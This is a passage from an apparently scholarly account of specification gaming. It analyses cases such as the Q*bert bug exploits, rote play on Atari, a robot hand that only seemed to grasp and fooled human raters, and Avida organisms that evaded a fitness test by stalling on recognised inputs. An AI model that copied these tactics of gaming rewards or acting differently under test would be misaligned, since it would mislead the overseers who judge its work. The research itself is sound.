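It is debatable whether box surfing counts as specification gaming. The paper lists it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited and calls such behaviour unwanted, yet it also counts surfing as one of the six stages that make the experiment impressive. The seekers were meant to find the hiders, and surfing let them do so. But the team wanted skills grounded in realistic physics, and no real seeker could travel like that. An untrained viewer might easily miss the problem, since a character gliding on a box looks normal enough in a video game.

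A variant of the game fits the definition better, and the hiders' strategy in it didn't rely on a fault in the physics. The researchers scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of an arena. Seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and hiders lost 3. The researchers hoped the hiders would learn to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues wrote that this was "completely surprising to us".

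The researchers tried different versions of a penalty for hiders who went too close to the walls, but the seekers ended up boxed into the corner every time. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away. The researchers had hoped for a large fort and didn't get one, but a viewer who knew only the rules would have seen nothing wrong, because the food was safe.

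## Atari agents: a bug worth a million points, and play learned by rote

The hide-and-seek team wrote its own rules, but researchers who train agents on Atari games inherit the rules, scoring and bugs of cartridges that other people programmed decades ago.

Hundreds of papers have used the Arcade Learning Environment. This software runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s, and gives the agent the score as reward. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2015) as a test of general ability, in which one learning algorithm has to handle many games designed only for human players.

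One of these games is Q\*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and landing on a cube changes its colour. When every cube has the target colour, the next level begins. Enemies roam the pyramid, and one of them, Coily, chases the player. A player who jumps off the edge normally loses a life.

### Breeding Q\*bert players

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s. They wanted to know whether the algorithm could perform as well as a more specialised method that OpenAI had published in 2017.

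Each agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights. In every round of training, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights, and had each copy play one game. It then shifted the original network towards the 50 best copies:

θ_new = θ + σ × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the list of network weights, εᵢ is the noise in the i-th ranked copy, σ sets the size of the noise, and wᵢ is that copy's share of the influence. The shares add up to 1 and depend only on rank. The top copy gets about 8% and the fiftieth about 0.02%, so a copy that won by a million points had no more influence than one that won by 25.

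The team did three training runs per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours, and tested each finished network in 30 episodes. Every episode began with a random number of "no-ops" (up to 30), steps in which the agent does nothing, so that the games would not all start alike. The team cut each episode off after 25,000 decisions, which at four frames per decision is 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play.

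In Q\*bert, the best run averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two runs averaged 16,673 (standard deviation 6) and 5,137 (standard deviation 4,094). The team also reimplemented the OpenAI method for comparison, and its best run scored 12,775.

### Flashing cubes and a fatal jump

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe two exploits in Q\*bert. In one, the agent completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube, apparently at random. The second level never starts, but the cubes flash and the agent gains points rapidly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit. The researchers wrote that they did not know why this happens.

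The game's score display could not show totals this high. According to Lehman and colleagues, it rolls over after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times in a good episode.

In the other exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until Coily is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it and dies, which earns the agent points, and the agent repeats this.

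The Freiburg team at first explained that the agent loses a life by jumping but earns enough points for a new one by killing Coily. That would make the behaviour a loophole in the scoring of a program that worked as its author intended. Two years later, Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attributed it to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The first explanation was wrong even though the replay had clearly shown the behaviour.

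### Eight episodes out of thirty

Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say which run produced which exploit, but the flashing cubes must belong to the first run, because no other run came near a million points. They add that the network did not always trigger the bug, and that 22 of its 30 test episodes ended with a low score.

These figures fit together. Suppose that eight episodes each scored H points and the other 22 each scored L:

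mean = (8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The second equation gives a gap of about 979,000 between H and L. Substituting that into the first gives H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. If the eight high scores varied, the low figure would rise to a few thousand, but the high figure would barely change, because the eight could not have averaged more than 987,000 even if the other 22 episodes had scored nothing.

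Someone who watched one of the 30 episodes at random would have had a 73% chance of missing the bug. They would need to watch ten new episodes from the same network for a better than 95% chance of seeing it.

The average is also a questionable guide to which method was better. The best Freiburg run had a mean score 20 times that of the best OpenAI run. But the OpenAI agent scored 12,775 in all 30 of its episodes, and the Freiburg agent usually scored far less than that, so the OpenAI agent had the higher median.

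Matching the suicidal jump to a run takes more guesswork. The second run is the best candidate because its scores were so steady. Every Q\*bert agent that scored the same in all 30 episodes had a total divisible by 25, so points apparently come in steps of 25. If so, the second run's mean of 16,673.3 and standard deviation of 6.2 can only come from 28 episodes at 16,675 and two at 16,650. An agent that repeats one trick until time runs out could produce scores like these, but so could one that plays an ordinary game and always dies at the same point. The team also trained Q\*bert agents with other settings, and the jump may come from one of those.

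### Score or video

Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say whether they first noticed the exploits in the scores or on video. They say that "visual inspection" showed how their agents differed from those trained by reinforcement learning, and they published clips of both exploits. So they did watch replays, but they may have used the scores to choose which ones.

The score from the flashing cubes was hard to overlook. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best published result at around 24,000. The standard deviation was also larger than the mean, which was another warning, because scores that cannot fall below zero vary that much only when a few episodes contribute most of the points.

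But the team also watched agents with unremarkable scores. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they saw the agent dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. If they routinely watched every game, they could have come across the flashing cubes without any prompting, though probably not in the first replay. They are more likely to have discovered the suicidal jump on video, since neither of the other two runs had an average score that would have stood out against 24,000.

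The team may not have been the first to see an agent exploit a bug in Q\*bert. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) mentions Q\*bert as a game in which an agent can exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. The paper cites only a personal communication from Ziyu Wang and does not describe the bug.

The Freiburg researchers told The Register, in remarks reprinted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert*, how they thought training had reached the flashing cubes. They said the agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. They suspected that one copy then hit the bug and scored highest in its round, which moved the network slightly towards that copy, and that more and more copies then hit the bug too. They thought ordinary reinforcement learning might never find the bug if it appears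 only after the agent has wasted time or lost a life.

### What outsiders made of it

The press described the exploits as both cheating and discovery. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018) referred to "underhanded tricks". The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found them.

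Warren Davis, who programmed the original arcade version of Q\*bert, said the clip of the flashing cubes "certainly doesn't look right". He could tell something was wrong because he knew what should happen after a level is finished. He did not expect the arcade machine to behave the same way but, according to TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, said he couldn't say much about a port he hadn't written.

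Other viewers can see the same clip as a success. Leswing, in *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game*, told readers that even if they had never played Qbert, "you can tell that the agent is crushing the game". Leswing already knew about the bug, so this isn't a fair test of what a naive viewer would notice, but it suggests that the exploit isn't visually obvious. The agent has finished the first level, and many games show flashing colours and a rising score when a player is doing well.

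Some Atari enthusiasts reasonably suspected the emulator. In a thread that LS650 (2018) opened on the forum AtariAge, one member noticed that the agent had thrown away its spare lives before finishing the level, and thought faulty emulation was a more likely cause than a trick nobody had ever seen. Within weeks, in a second thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened, another member reported that he had reproduced the bug on his own Atari by copying the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Kotaku also reports that players have duplicated it in tool-assisted runs, in which software helps them control the game precisely. If the console report is right, the bug is in the game, not in the researchers' software.

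A third player in the second thread recalled triggering the bug repeatedly, years before, by tugging at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. He had always died before he could use it. He had seen the strange colours but didn't think he had ever noticed the extra points, whereas the researchers had a program that added up every point. He also described the jump with Coily as a trick that worked every time. These are memories on a web forum, but they make it doubtful that no human had found either exploit.

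Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. In 2020 a member of the first thread proposed that Coily can end up one row too low as the level ends. Coily's position would then keep overwriting the neighbouring memory cell, which holds the bonus countdown, so the countdown would never reach zero. The member called this "just a theory" and had not tested it by inspecting a running game's memory.

### Playing from memory

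Someone who knows Q\*bert can at least see that the flashing cubes are odd, but memorized play is harder to spot. In Space Invaders, the best Freiburg agent hit the mother ship with 100% accuracy whenever it crossed the top of the screen. A replay alone cannot show whether an agent like this is aiming or has memorized when to fire.

In early Atari research, an agent could score well by memorising one good sequence of actions, without using the picture on the screen. This was possible because neither the original console nor the Arcade Learning Environment had a source of randomness. Machado and colleagues explain that every game started in the same state and that the same actions always led to the same outcome.

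Across both methods and two lengths of training, Chrabaszcz and colleagues in Freiburg report 12 sets of Q\*bert scores. In nine of them the standard deviation is zero, meaning that all 30 episodes ended with the same score despite the random no-ops. In those nine sets, 30 episodes could provide little more evidence than one. The repetition doesn't prove that the networks had memorised anything, because a network that always reacts to the same picture in the same way will also repeat itself in a game without randomness.

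Some of the researchers behind the Arcade Learning Environment wrote an algorithm called the Brute to find out how far memory alone could go. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the rewards that followed, in a branching tree. If moving left three times and then firing hit an alien once, it will do so every time, so the Brute has to try each sequence only once. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total reward, then plays it again, with an occasional random action that might lead to a higher total. It never learns what an alien is, and nothing it learns in one situation carries over to another.

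Bellemare and colleagues first described the Brute briefly in 2015. According to Machado and colleagues, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. It did less well in their own later test, which used a different procedure and compared it with two learning algorithms on five games. One of the algorithms was DQN, the neural-network agent that DeepMind had used to make Atari games a famous test. After 50 million frames of training, the Brute was well ahead of both algorithms in Asterix and Space Invaders, and behind in the other three games.

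### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues then added randomness to the controls. At each time step, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability ς and otherwise carries out the action the agent has chosen. They called this "sticky actions" and set ς to 0.25.

The change hardly affects an agent that reacts to what it sees. On average, a new action arrives a third of a frame late, since ς / (1 − ς) = 1/3, which is about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. The change disrupts a memorised sequence much more. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first delay, the game may take a different course that the remaining moves no longer fit.

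The average scores with and without sticky actions were:

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Space Invaders, the Brute scored more than twice as much as DQN without sticky actions, but less than a quarter as much with them. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute was substantially affected. This is accurate for DQN, which never lost more than 11%, but slightly understates the effect on the other learning algorithm, which lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders.

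Random no-ops, which the Freiburg team used, are a weaker remedy. Using up to 30 no-ops gives at most 31 different starts, and after the start the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with random no-ops, and that in Freeway the no-ops make no difference.

It is unclear whether sticky actions would have prevented the flashing cubes. They should disrupt any bug that needs inputs timed to the exact frame. But if a person can trigger this bug by hand after a pause of "a split second", its timing may be loose enough for an agent to learn it anyway.

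### Whether rote play is specification gaming

The Arcade Learning Environment uses game scores to measure whether an algorithm can learn to make good decisions in many situations. The Brute gets a high score in Space Invaders without learning to do this, so judged by the benchmark's purpose, it is gaming the specification. If the aim were only a high score, this would not be specification gaming, because the Brute plays within the rules and doesn't exploit a bug.

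The Brute's designers built it to exploit the missing randomness, so its behaviour was no surprise. A better example is HyperNEAT-GGP, a system that evolved neural networks to play Atari games. According to Machado and colleagues, Hausknecht and Stone tested the role of determinism in its success in 2015. Networks that had evolved in deterministic games did significantly worse once the researchers added mild randomness, whereas networks that had evolved with some randomness did worse in the deterministic games but were more robust to randomness. Evolution had apparently favoured memorised play, although nobody had intended it to.

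Machado and colleagues do not say what first made anyone suspect rote play. The suspicion may not have come from a strange result, since anyone who knew that the emulator contained no randomness could work out that memorising moves would score well, and then write a program to find out how well. Watching agents play would not have raised the suspicion, because a memorised game of Space Invaders looks the same as a skilful one.

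Krakovna and colleagues argue that a loophole in a game is unimportant if the game is only a benchmark. This holds quite well for the flashing cubes, which the Freiburg team even listed among its contributions as evidence that the algorithm could find novel solutions. But rote play matters even in a benchmark, because it undermines the comparison between learning algorithms that the benchmark exists to make.

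### Atari testing since then

Sticky actions soon became common practice. *Dopamine* (2018), a framework for Atari experiments, turned them on by default. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores but did not change which of the two learning algorithms scored higher. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) adopted the same 25% setting in a stricter set of test rules. Researchers did not fully agree on when to apply it. The paper called for randomness in both training and testing, whereas Go-Explore, an algorithm that does very well in the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, had been trained without it.

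Sticky actions don't address errors in the games or in the scoring. When Toromanoff and colleagues tried to let episodes run without a time limit, an emulator bug consistently made BattleZone get stuck forever, and less often Yar's Revenge. They write that they found such bugs "by chance" and that other games probably have them too. They also questioned a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 without watching any play. Good agents never die in Atlantis, so their scores depend almost entirely on playing time, and that total seemed impossible in the 30 minutes allowed. They attributed it to a mistake about the time limit, so the agent's play was probably not at fault.

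The score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over at a million, as Q\*bert's does at 99,999, but the Arcade Learning Environment counted the Montezuma's Revenge rollover as a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on Go-Explore, reports a fix for this bug and notes that no earlier agent had scored enough to trigger it. The Go-Explore agents also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, since dying carried no penalty. For those agents, the researchers ended the episode at the first death.

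*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a certain platform loses the key and gains points. Since another key appears in the first room after a while, the agent can fetch it and repeat the jump indefinitely. The researchers found the bug during exploration, but the paper does not explain what drew their attention to it.

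Their remedy is an automatic check of the screen. The software discards a line of play if a reward arrives while the pixels match a stored view of the room and a second visual condition holds. The check needs no human viewer, but it works only because someone had already found the bug and could describe what it looks like.

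## Robot arms that flipped the block, moved the table or only seemed to grasp

Researchers who train a robot arm usually have no ready-made score, as Atari researchers do, so they have to turn an instruction such as "put this brick on that one" into a reward themselves. These instructions are so simple that anyone should be able to see when the arm fails. That was true in one well-known case, but in two others, what a viewer notices depends on where they look and where the camera is.

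### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They modelled the arm on a real one in their laboratory. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time.

When the arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards for the stages along the way, much as Randløv and Alstrøm had done for their bicycle. In its simplest form, the published scheme has three levels:

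| State of the task | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The 0.25 was meant to reward grasping. Popov and colleagues reasoned that a brick could be that high "only" if the arm was holding it. But a program has to measure the height at a particular point on the brick. While the team was designing the rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. They explain that the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point.

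They do not say which point it was. Krakovna and colleagues say it was the bottom face, as does *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that Krakovna began in 2018. That would explain the flip, because turning the brick upside down raises its bottom face from height zero, on the table, to the full height of the brick. With any threshold lower than that, flipping the brick earns as much reward as lifting it.

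These retellings treat the height of the bottom face as the reward for the whole stacking task, but in the paper only one intermediate reward was faulty. The difference affects what a researcher could have learned from the scores. If the flip earned the published 0.25, it added at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points per attempt, while policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. The score curve would have shown that the arm wasn't stacking, but not that it wasn't grasping, since an arm that lifts the brick and just holds it is also limited to 37.5 points. The team also had arms that learned to grasp the brick and got no further, when they were rewarded for reaching and grasping but given no other guidance.

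A single replay would have revealed the flip, since the brick was visibly upside down on the table. The paper links to a video of the flip and of two other "unexpected failure cases". In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it did not stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The team therefore had footage, but the paper does not mention who first noticed the flip or whether a score had prompted them to look. The researchers tested each agent in ten attempts after every 30 training attempts, so they had plenty of both scores and behaviour to examine.

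Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. The first requirement alone rules out the flip.

### The table that moved

FetchPush is a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a block across a table to a target position. It belongs to a set of tasks that *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced for Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments. The reward is all or nothing. In the current version, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the block has reached its goal when

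distance between block and target < 0.05 m

The formula depends on the block's position but not on how the block got there. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, an arm in this environment brought the block to its target by moving the table.

The list gives Chopra as the author of the original report, a 2018 issue on Gym's GitHub page. It credits the example to Matthew Rahtz, who later co-wrote DeepMind's post on specification gaming. The entry is one sentence long and, unlike the one for the Lego brick, has no video. It is unclear from the entry whether Chopra saw the table move or worked it out from the coordinates, or how often it happened.

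According to the list, the arm had learned by hindsight experience replay, a method that helps when successes are rare. If the arm misses the target, the algorithm treats the place where the block ended up as the target and learns from the attempt as though it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* acknowledges that this substitution changes the training experience "in an unprincipled way", although its researchers had not found that it made learning unstable in practice.

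Hindsight would make it easy to learn to push the table. If the arm bumped the table by accident and the block shifted 10 centimetres with it, the algorithm would store this as a successful example of moving a block 10 centimetres. Nothing in the algorithm would favour examples in which the arm pushed the block itself.

A viewer watching only the block would see it reach the target and could miss the trick, but one watching the arm would probably notice it pushing in the wrong place. In a close-up of a plain tabletop with no edges in view, the block would appear to slide across the table, because the surface looks the same whether or not it is moving. The target must have been fixed to the room rather than the table, since otherwise moving the table would not have brought the block any closer.

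A simple calculation would be more reliable than any of these views:

movement across the table = movement of the block − movement of the table

If the block and the table have both moved 20 centimetres to the left, the arm has not pushed the block across the table. Detecting this requires a record of the table's position, and a researcher who assumes that the table stays put has little reason to keep one.

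It isn't clear whether the objective or a bug was to blame. If the designers meant to fix the table to the floor and failed, the fault was in the simulator. If they gave the table a realistic weight and the arm was strong enough to shove it, the physics was sound and the objective left out a condition. Either way, the arm did not slide the block over the table, which was the task. That might not matter to someone who only needed the block at a certain point in the room, at least until the table was too heavy for the arm to move. Physical conditions have also caused other controllers trained in simulation to fail.

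### Turning people's choices into a reward

Designers can avoid writing a faulty reward formula by having people judge the agent's behaviour instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without giving them any reward from the environment. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip or answered "tie" or "can't tell".

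A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from these choices. It assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, based on the agent's observations and actions. Writing R_A and R_B for the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the model assumed that

P(a person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal and about 88% if clip A is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities match the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to get as much predicted reward as it can. As the agent improves, people compare new clips of it, and the predictor learns from those comparisons too.

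The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents came close to the results of ordinary training on most of the simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour and only had to recognise a backflip, without defining one.

The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a viewer cannot see torque, and they told the contractors who compared the clips to judge only events they had seen. The researchers also suspected that short clips of Q\*bert were confusing, which might explain why an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level.

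They also expected people to make mistakes, so their final model included a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This lowers a predicted preference of 88% to 0.9 × 88% + 5%, or about 84%. Random mistakes fall on both sides and mostly cancel out with enough comparisons.

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to grasp it. When every viewer is fooled in the same way, their mistakes don't cancel out. The list and DeepMind's post both cite the paper as the source of this case, but the paper doesn't mention it.

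The illusion works because everything along the same line of sight lands on the same spot in a single camera's picture, whatever its distance. If the object is 1 metre from the camera and the hand hovers 10 centimetres in front of it, the hand looks only about 11% larger than it would at the object's distance (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). That difference is easy to miss in a clip that lasts a second or two, especially for someone who has never seen the hand from any other position.

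If a real grasp and a fake one look alike, people have no reason to prefer either, but they prefer both to a hand that is nowhere near the object. The reward predictor fits those choices best by giving the real and the fake grasp the same high reward. The predictor may well have had enough information to tell them apart, since the agent's observations need not come from the evaluators' camera, but it was trained to predict human choices, which did not distinguish between the two. Hovering in front of an object is also much easier than closing fingers around it, so the agent was likely to find the fake grasp first.

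OpenAI writes that the agent's policy tricked the evaluators. For this to happen, it was enough that people chose clips with the hand in that position and training then made the position more common. The agent did not need any notion of a camera or an evaluator.

Collecting more comparisons can correct some other errors. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the real objective, and a person could correct it later by preferring a clip in which the agent scored to one of those rallies. But more comparisons from the same camera reinforce the fake grasp, because the person approves of it each time. The "can't tell" option helps only if the evaluator notices that the clip doesn't show whether the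 arm has grasped the object.

OpenAI's post does not say how the researchers noticed the problem. They had access to the simulation, so they could have turned the camera or checked whether the object moved with the hand. The post also doesn't say whether the evaluators were contractors or the researchers themselves. The team used both for the paper's experiments.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. It reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no figures, such as how often people mistook the fake grasp for a real one before and after the change. The animation in the post already includes the lines, so the fake grasp is easier to spot there than in the scene the evaluators first saw.

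In earlier cases, such as Krčah's somersaulting poles, researchers could check the score by watching a replay because the score did not depend on what viewers saw. Here the score came from people's judgements of video clips, so viewers watching another replay from the same angle would have made the same mistake. To correct it, they needed more information, such as a depth cue, a second camera or a reading from the simulator.

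### Machines that watch robots

Researchers now often use vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input, to judge robot videos. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models on 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects, drawn from 14 public collections, 12 from real robots and two from simulations.

The models' performance depended more on what a viewer had to see than on the type of robot or task. The models were almost always right when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, but did little better than guessing when success depended on contact. In assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded 0.60 in balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of successes and failures it judged correctly), where guessing scores 0.50. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models tended to assume success when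 the evidence was ambiguous.

The flipped brick should be easy for such a judge to catch, because the red brick never ends up on top of the blue one. The fake grasp is harder, because the judge must tell whether the fingers touch the object. The moving table could also fool the judge, because the block does reach its target.

Models can also err in the other direction, by judging successes to be failures. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on simulating robots with generated video, reports a check of OpenAI's GPT-5 against human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 was given 32 frames from each clip and agreed with the human label on 78 clips. It correctly rejected 45 of the 50 failures but recognised only 33 of the 50 successes, so its errors mostly ran the opposite way from those in *FailBench*. The check treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot count failures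 that fooled both GPT-5 and the person.

These figures also do not show how well a judge would perform against an agent trained to satisfy it. Three quarters of the failures in *FailBench* occurred naturally, whereas training against a judge favours whatever failures the judge misses. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case of this from 2019, credited to Singh. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from an image classifier trained to recognise success from pictures of the goal. The arm learned to move in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had not included that kind of failure.

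## Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Avida is a program for studying evolution whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. It has no robot arm, arena or game to watch, so researchers have no picture to re-examine, as they would with a fake grasp that had fooled a viewer. Discover magazine (2005) described researchers at Michigan State University following the organisms by scanning columns of numbers as they scrolled down a screen.

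### Programs that earn processor time

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each organism has a genome, which is a list of simple instructions, and a simulated processor that carries them out. To reproduce, the organism copies its genome into a new region of memory, one instruction at a time. The copying sometimes puts a random instruction in place of the right one, which makes the offspring a mutant. In the experiments in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, each newborn overwrites a randomly chosen organism, so fast copiers gradually crowd out slow ones.

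Organisms can also earn extra processor time by returning the right answer to a task, such as adding two binary numbers that Avida supplies. An organism with twice as much processor time runs its copying code twice as fast. The code for the task has to arise by mutation. In Adami's early experiments, according to Discover, an organism might start by reading a number and returning it unchanged, and within six months he could reliably get populations to evolve addition. When he looked at how they did it, some of the methods were obvious, but others "seemed completely insane".

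Avida therefore gives researchers a lot to inspect, but they can take in very little of it at a glance. Ofria and Wilke write in a chapter on the software that a computer makes it easy to measure any quantity with arbitrary precision. Ofria chose the right quantity to measure in one of his own experiments, but the experiment went wrong because he measured it in the wrong place.

### A rate that should have stayed flat

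Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, under which the fastest copier doesn't always win. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* reports that selection in those conditions favours the group of related genomes with the highest average replication rate. Suppose organism A makes 10 copies in the time organism B makes 8, but mutations cripple 40% of A's copies and only 10% of B's. A leaves 6 working offspring and B leaves 7.2.

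To study this robustness by itself, Ofria tried to stop organisms from gaining an advantage by performing tasks and copying themselves faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused at every mutation and timed how fast the mutant copied itself in a test environment, away from the rest of the population. It eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and let the others stay.

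Under this rule, the population should never speed up. If no child is faster than its parent, no later descendant can be faster than the founder:

rate of descendant ≤ … ≤ rate of child ≤ rate of founder

At first the replication rates did stay constant. Then they began to rise.

Researchers expect the replication rate to rise in an ordinary Avida experiment, but here the rise was a warning because Ofria had designed the experiment to prevent it. In a second-hand account to Software Engineering Daily, Jeff Clune, who was Ofria's doctoral student, said Ofria's response was "That's impossible".

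The system compared replication rates in the test environment, but the rising rates were observed in the population. The contradiction therefore meant that either the system was failing to eliminate fast mutants, or mutants replicated at a different rate in the test than in the population.

After what Lehman and colleagues call "a period of surprise and confusion", Ofria discovered that he was giving the organisms the same input numbers in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. A mutant that did not replicate in the test was no faster than its parent, so it passed. In the population, where the numbers varied, it replicated faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues do not say what led Ofria to look at the inputs.

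An organism could evolve this response without any notion of being tested. Suppose the test always supplies the numbers 5 and 12. The system then eliminates every improved mutant except those whose code happens to stall on those numbers. Any descendant that loses the stall looks faster than its parent and gets eliminated, while one that keeps it can improve in any other way undetected. This would explain why the rates stayed flat for a while, since the first such mutant had to arise by chance, and why they could then keep rising.

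Discover gives a slightly different account, in which the organisms "stopped processing numbers" when they recognised a test. This suggests that they skipped the tasks and copied themselves at the basic speed. Either behaviour would pass the test. Discover's account appeared when the experiment was recent, while Ofria co-wrote the version by Lehman and colleagues, which appeared 15 years later. The difference affects what Ofria could have noticed. A mutant that skips tasks looks unremarkable in the test, but one that halts has a measured replication rate of zero and still leaves many descendants. If the later account is right, the individual test results contained a clue as obvious as the rising curve.

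### Doing the task half the time

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in the population, so that they could not recognize the test by particular numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time.

To see why that works, suppose an organism copies itself at speed 1 if it does no task and at speed 2 if it does one. A mutant that always does the task copies itself at speed 2 in the test, and the system eliminates it. Another mutant does the task only when the first random number it receives is odd. It has a 50% chance of getting an even number in the test and looking no faster than its parent.

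Out of 100 such mutants, about 50 pass. Those that pass keep receiving new numbers in the population, do the task about half the time, and average a speed of roughly 1.5. The system tests an organism only when a mutation occurs, so exact copies of a survivor keep the extra speed without having to pass again.

The same reasoning works for any share of the time:

| Share of time doing the task | Chance of passing the test | Average speed in the population |
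|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

The test is certain to catch only mutants that do the task every time. Ofria could have made it stricter by repeating it with new numbers. With ten repeats, only about one in a thousand of the mutants that do the task half the time would pass (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). But a mutant that does the task 1% of the time would still pass about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and small gains add up over thousands of generations.

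The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer escape elimination by replicating slowly only in a separate test. Because each organism was compared with earlier ancestors as well as its parent, a lineage also could not speed up in small steps.

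Lehman and colleagues put the case under misspecified fitness functions, although the only stated objective here was Ofria's rule about which mutants to eliminate. He wanted organisms that did not speed up, but the rule only eliminated those that sped up in the test. The system measured and eliminated mutants as he had told it to, so by the rough criterion of whether correct code would have prevented the exploit, the problem was a bad objective rather than a bug.

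According to Clune, this story launched the anecdote collection. Elizabeth Ostrowski, a member of the laboratory, had suggested that somebody write such stories down. Her suggestion was sensible, since Clune's own memory of the date was imprecise. In 2018 he said the story was about ten years old, but Discover had already printed it in 2005.

### High scores from an almost empty network

A curve that rises when it should stay flat shows that something is wrong, but not where. In a later case involving Clune and two colleagues, the first sign of a problem was the structure of the evolved object.

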